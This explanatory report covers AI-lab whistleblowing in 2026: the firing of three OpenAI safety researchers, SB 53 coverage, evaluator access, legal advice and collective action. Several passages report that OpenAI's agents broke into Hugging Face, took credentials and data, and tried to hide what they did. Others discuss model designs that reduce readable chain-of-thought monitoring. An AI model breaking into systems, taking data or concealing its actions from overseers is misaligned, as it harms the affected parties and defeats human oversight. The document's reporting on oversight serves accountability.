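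Companies have reason to be cautious. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. METR itself disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The bigger weakness for employees is that neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill protects reports made to evaluators. An Anthropic employee who talks to METR has the company's permission, which is useful evidence if the company later punishes her for it. But the company sets the limits of that permission, and a conversation about a model's dangers can drift into its architecture, which the permission may not cover. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information, one of them, Tomek Korbak, said that former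 colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules for such conversations. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees knew what they could safely discuss.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. Bank inspectors have legal powers, and a bank can't choose them or send them away. METR publishes more than bank inspectors usually do. Donations pay for its work, so it doesn't need the developer's money, but it depends on the developer to cooperate and let it back in.

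### Advice from outside

An employee who trusts neither the internal channel nor the evaluator can get advice before deciding what to do. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, even internally. The company's lawyers are not a substitute, because they must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass her report to the government.

A lawyer can check which statute covers an employee, whether her equity is at risk, and what she may copy or keep. The order of her reports can also matter. Someone who suspects securities fraud may need to write to the SEC before she tells her manager, as Paul Somers learned after Digital Realty dismissed him. AIWI's Contact Hub connects AI employees with support groups and pro bono lawyers, and AIWI also offers defence grants. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

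Lawyers can rarely tell an employee whether a danger she suspects is real. AIWI's anonymous Third Opinion service is meant to help her find out. She and the service choose an expert together, and she submits through a secure platform a question that contains no confidential information.

Suppose an employee's company has declared a model safe because it failed a dangerous task 20 times in a row. She could ask an expert how much 20 failures prove, without naming the company, the model or the task. The expert could tell her that a model with a 5% success rate would still fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If the company plans to let millions of people use the model, 20 attempts are far too few. The answer might persuade her managers to run more tests, and if they refused, it would help her show that her concern was reasonable.

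Other questions are harder for an employee to ask without revealing secrets. If the danger comes from an unusual training method, which few companies may be using, the outside expert may need a description of the method to judge the danger. Providing one could break the employee's confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside experts. She would do better to show the question to her lawyer before sending it.

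## Dismissals and a public resignation at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. No court or regulator has publicly examined the dispute.

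### What the three worked on

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text, called the chain of thought, gives people a chance to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with Wang as a co-author, argued that developers should preserve this chance, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less.

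In August Balesni and colleagues proposed that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

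Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. She and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to do this, according to a post of hers quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, the three researchers say in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

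All three also spoke publicly. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. On 11 September, about three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

### The leak inquiry

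On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened a leak inquiry, and its security team questioned the three researchers and others.

Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

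| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details first | The same |
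| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

The two sides broadly agree about the inquiry, the use of Signal and the dismissals, but disagree about whether the three broke a clear rule and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. OpenAI says they violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, but it has not said publicly what they mishandled. The three say they never received a written explanation.

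OpenAI may be silent to protect its secrets or the researchers' privacy, or because its evidence is weak. Astral Codex Ten considers it most likely that the company was angry about the leak and fired some people close to it to make a point. That is possible, but there is too little public evidence to rank the explanations. Wang's case looks the strangest. She says OpenAI fired her for opening the email, yet its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her accessing it. OpenAI may have objected to something she did afterwards, but if so it has not said what.

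### The letter and the reaction in Congress

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. In it, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers continue talking openly with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with external organisations, so that staff would know what was allowed.

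OpenAI had already told its staff in a memo that it strongly agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The next day, it publicly defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Agreeing with the letter required little of the company, so its November contracts with four outside assessors are better evidence that it meant to keep the first promise. Mowshowitz suggests that clear rules on outside contact would be another early test.

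Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams. He had already led 28 members of Congress in asking about the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI about the break-ins, including whether the company had rejected any advice from its Safety and Security Committee.

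By early December, no answer to Casar's October demand had become public, nor had any lawsuit or labour complaint by the three. Agencies often handle complaints confidentially, so a complaint may still exist.

### Whether the law protected them

California's SB 53 applies to OpenAI, but it mainly protects "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with serious safety risks. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that the wording probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could read it more narrowly. Korbak and Balesni would have a good case for being covered because both helped investigate a serious incident. Wang also worked on a safety team, but it is harder to judge whether she would qualify because less is publicly known about her duties.

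The conversations with METR are harder to protect, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers reports to private evaluators. If OpenAI fired Korbak only because of how he talked to METR, neither law would help him, however important the information was. He might have had protection if he had sent the same information to the attorney general.

The researchers would therefore have to rely on what they said inside the company. Korbak says he repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning (dpa-AFX, *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns*, 2026). Balesni took his proposal to a board member. But SB 53 would protect these reports only if they disclosed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53 itself.

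Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Balesni's messages to the executive more closely resembled a policy proposal or a report of a violation. If he said that the industry should agree not to build models with hidden reasoning, he was proposing a policy, and a court might not treat that as a report. He would have reported a violation if he said that OpenAI's next model would hide its reasoning and that this broke a promise in the company's published safety framework.

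Concerns about the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified for protection. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The researchers could try to rely on the law's clause on deception, because OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they did. But the researchers would have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself, in a way that indicated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

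If a researcher got past these obstacles and showed that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons", in the words of the statute reproduced by FindLaw.

OpenAI could point out that hundreds of its employees reportedly signed the July petition and that no one has accused it of firing them all. The researchers could ask how it treated others who used Signal. If less outspoken colleagues had sent outsiders disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the rule would look like an excuse for firing the researchers. Federal labour officials made a similar argument against Google in 2020. Google said it had fired several employees for violating security policies. The officials alleged that it enforced those policies only against people who had organised their colleagues, which Google denied, according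 to CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say*.

OpenAI could also have sincerely but wrongly believed that Balesni had leaked a design. If it fired him for that reason alone, it treated him unfairly but did not retaliate against him for a safety report, and whistleblower law gives him no remedy for a careless investigation.

If a researcher asked a California court for a temporary order, Korbak's statement that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns would support her request. LawAI puts the state's maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000, about a week's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. An employee might also claim wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Gantt mentions in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, but in California the employee has to identify a law that expresses the policy.

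The federal bill would remove the need to argue about who is a covered employee and would protect reports of smaller dangers, but it would still not protect what Korbak told METR. Legislators could fill this gap without letting staff talk to anyone they like. They could protect what staff tell an evaluator the developer has brought in, as long as it concerns the subject the evaluator came to examine. Korbak's conversations about the Hugging Face logs might then have qualified, though a conversation about Astra's design probably would not have.

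### Why OpenAI guards its designs

An idea for a better model can be worth billions of dollars and still be short enough to explain in a phone call. OpenAI can't make the idea secret again once it leaks. A rival who hears it does not need to steal any files, and a foreign government could pass it to its own companies.

Secrecy about designs can also serve safety. When The Information published its story, Pachocki worried about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leaker who exposed such a design to stop it could instead teach competitors how to build it. Anthropic withholds its model architectures even from METR because it considers the risk of a leak too high. SB 53 also requires the attorney general's yearly report on whistleblowing to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security (Public.law, *Business and Professions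 Code section 22757.14*).

Disappearing messages make a leak harder to investigate. Suppose 20 employees know a secret that reaches a newspaper. Eighteen can show the company everything they wrote to outsiders, but two cannot because their messages have disappeared. The company cannot tell an innocent person who is careful about security from a leaker who has destroyed the evidence. It could reasonably take both employees off secret projects. Firing them is harder to justify, especially if many people used such messages and nobody had clearly forbidden it.

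The researchers reply that unclear rules also stop conversations the company should want. Suppose safety staff would have 100 useful conversations with an evaluator in a year, five of which would stray into secrets. If the rules are clear, staff can avoid those five. If the rules are unclear and staff could lose their jobs for breaking them, they might avoid 80, including those five. The company would prevent the same five leaks but lose 75 other conversations that could have exposed a dangerous mistake.

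OpenAI's interest in secrecy justifies strict rules but not vague ones. The company could name an approved messaging app that keeps records, list the forbidden topics and appoint someone to answer questions the same day. Staff might still hesitate to criticise their managers in messages those managers can read. An outside law firm could hold the records and open them only during a leak inquiry.

The phone searches may worry people who have never spoken to METR. A personal phone can contain messages to a lawyer or a regulator, and an employee who refuses to unlock it may look guilty. Astral Codex Ten advises worried AI staff to contact lawyers at the non-profit Psst through Signal, on a personal device. It also warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to report it has probably read it more than once. An employee who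 has read about the searches may expect a higher *q*, the chance of retaliation, even for a legally protected report.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. The company accused them of leaking, according to a person quoted in Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

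Aschenbrenner's account is different. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from espionage, particularly by China, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company gave him an official warning for this. Several months later it fired him over a document about safety and security that he had sent to outside researchers, which he says was normal practice at the time. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him. He says in thezvi's *OpenAI #8* that before the firing, investigators questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

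If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the pending federal bill would fit his case well. The bill covers reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and the remark about the memo would be direct evidence that his report contributed to his dismissal. California's general law would have helped him only if he had suspected a violation of law.

His account may also help explain why OpenAI said so little to the three researchers in 2026. An employer that states its reasons gives the employee evidence to use in court, so a cautious lawyer may advise saying as little as possible. A law that required a written reason for dismissing anyone who had recently raised a safety concern would remove the advantage of saying little. It would also help an employer that had a good reason, because that reason would be on record before the dispute.

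In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. She had also warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to Demand Progress' *AI Companies Dismiss Safety Warnings in Pursuit of Profits*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to Ropek (2026), *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*.

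Both could be true, since an executive can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, and a company has to take a discrimination complaint seriously. Sayidali and colleagues argue that everyone still at the company takes a message from how hard it is to prove retaliation in such a case. The personnel files that might settle the question are usually confidential unless someone sues.

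SB 53 would do little to protect Beiermeister, because harm from a chatbot's erotica falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Section 1102.5 might protect her for warning about child exploitation if she reasonably believed that the weak safeguards broke a law. Under the federal bill, she could describe the product as a danger to public health. Gantt gives the similar example of an employee who reports that chatbots encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes.

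### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had previously worked on pre-training at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues at both companies sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

Supporters and critics both called him a whistleblower. He rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He probably would not count as a whistleblower under the law either, because he did not accuse Anthropic of a violation or describe a specific danger to an official. If he had posted the same words while still employed and Anthropic had fired him, whistleblower law would probably not have protected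 him.

His warning nevertheless had more political effect than most protected disclosures. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, according to The Irish Times. At the end of the month several AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can be fined for breaking it.

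Non-profits concerned about AI quickly promoted the resignation, so some critics saw it as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and sought advice afterwards. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

A general warning like Coxon's can make other people feel able to speak openly. Many AI researchers already shared his fears but worried about seeming alarmist. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon posted warnings under their own names. Voters and politicians can also understand such a warning without technical knowledge, and a company can't suppress it as a trade secret.

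Nobody can check Coxon's warning the way they can check a test result. It does not identify a document for a regulator to demand or a model to withdraw, and a regulator cannot fine a company because a former employee is frightened. In a follow-up letter about the Hugging Face incident, Casar complained that OpenAI had not explained what happened to the credentials and data its models took. Coxon's warning could make more politicians want an explanation, but only someone with access to the logs could tell them whether OpenAI's explanation was true.

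Evidence of a specific danger can lead to a fine, a recall or a repair. It also exposes the whistleblower to more risk, because few people may have had access to it and it may include trade secrets. It may not interest anyone outside the field, even if the danger is serious.

METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, based on OpenAI's own logs, in late August. Coxon called it a shock and resigned days later. Korbak, whom OpenAI fired a month after that, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. His authorised work with the evaluator therefore contributed to the most influential public warning of the year, though neither he nor Coxon was a whistleblower in the legal sense.

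Other researchers who resign are unlikely to get the response Coxon did. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later gave a similar warning, but he did not become nearly as well known. In February a researcher had quit OpenAI over its advertising plans and explained why in the New York Times, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. No comparable political response followed. Coxon spoke when people were already alarmed about the summer's break-ins, and a researcher can use a resignation to draw attention only once.

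### Acting together

Employees who stay can band together to try to pressure their company. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions, protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The act does not protect supervisors, so it would probably exclude a vice president such as Beiermeister and might exclude a senior researcher who directs a team.

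The requirement about working conditions limits its use for AI safety. Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety demands pass the test anyway, including better whistleblower protection, outside audits and more staff for safety teams. Employees could also object to AI that improves itself, because it might replace them. They probably could not argue that human extinction would be bad for working conditions, because, according to the essay, a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else.

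The July petition was clearly a joint effort, but its signatories asked the government to slow down an industry, so a company could argue that the petition did not concern working conditions. California also forbids employers from punishing employees for political activity, which may protect the signatories better.

The three researchers' request for clear rules on outside contact fits labour law more easily, because those rules determine what an employee can be fired for. Korbak, Balesni and Wang sent their letter only after OpenAI had dismissed them. If they had made the request together while they still worked there, and the company had fired them for it, they might have had a stronger claim under the labour act than under SB 53, because they would not have needed to show any danger of catastrophe.

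Employees can also refuse certain work as a group. The act generally protects a strike over working conditions, but the company may hire replacements. Employees who strike over something else can lose their jobs, and their main protection is that they are hard to replace. Astral Codex Ten imagines staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly refusing to build "looped transformers", a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor. The companies themselves might break antitrust law by agreeing not to build it, while agreements between employee groups attract less scrutiny. The essay acknowledges that this may be on the edge of legality, particularly if the chief executives quietly arranged it, and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the design.

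Help under the act also comes slowly to someone who has already lost her job. SpaceX fired several employees linked to a June 2022 open letter that criticised Elon Musk. Prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, issued a complaint in January 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024). The fired workers also alleged that managers had shown employees screenshots of private Signal chats, according to HuffPost's *SpaceX Illegally Fired 8 Workers Who Criticized Elon Musk*. A complaint is only an accusation, and a judge, the board's members and then a federal court may all consider it.

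The board can order a company to take workers back and pay their lost wages, but it generally can't award punitive damages. Some state whistleblower laws allow them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee normally has six months to file a charge with the board, which gives Korbak, Balesni and Wang until about the end of March 2027.
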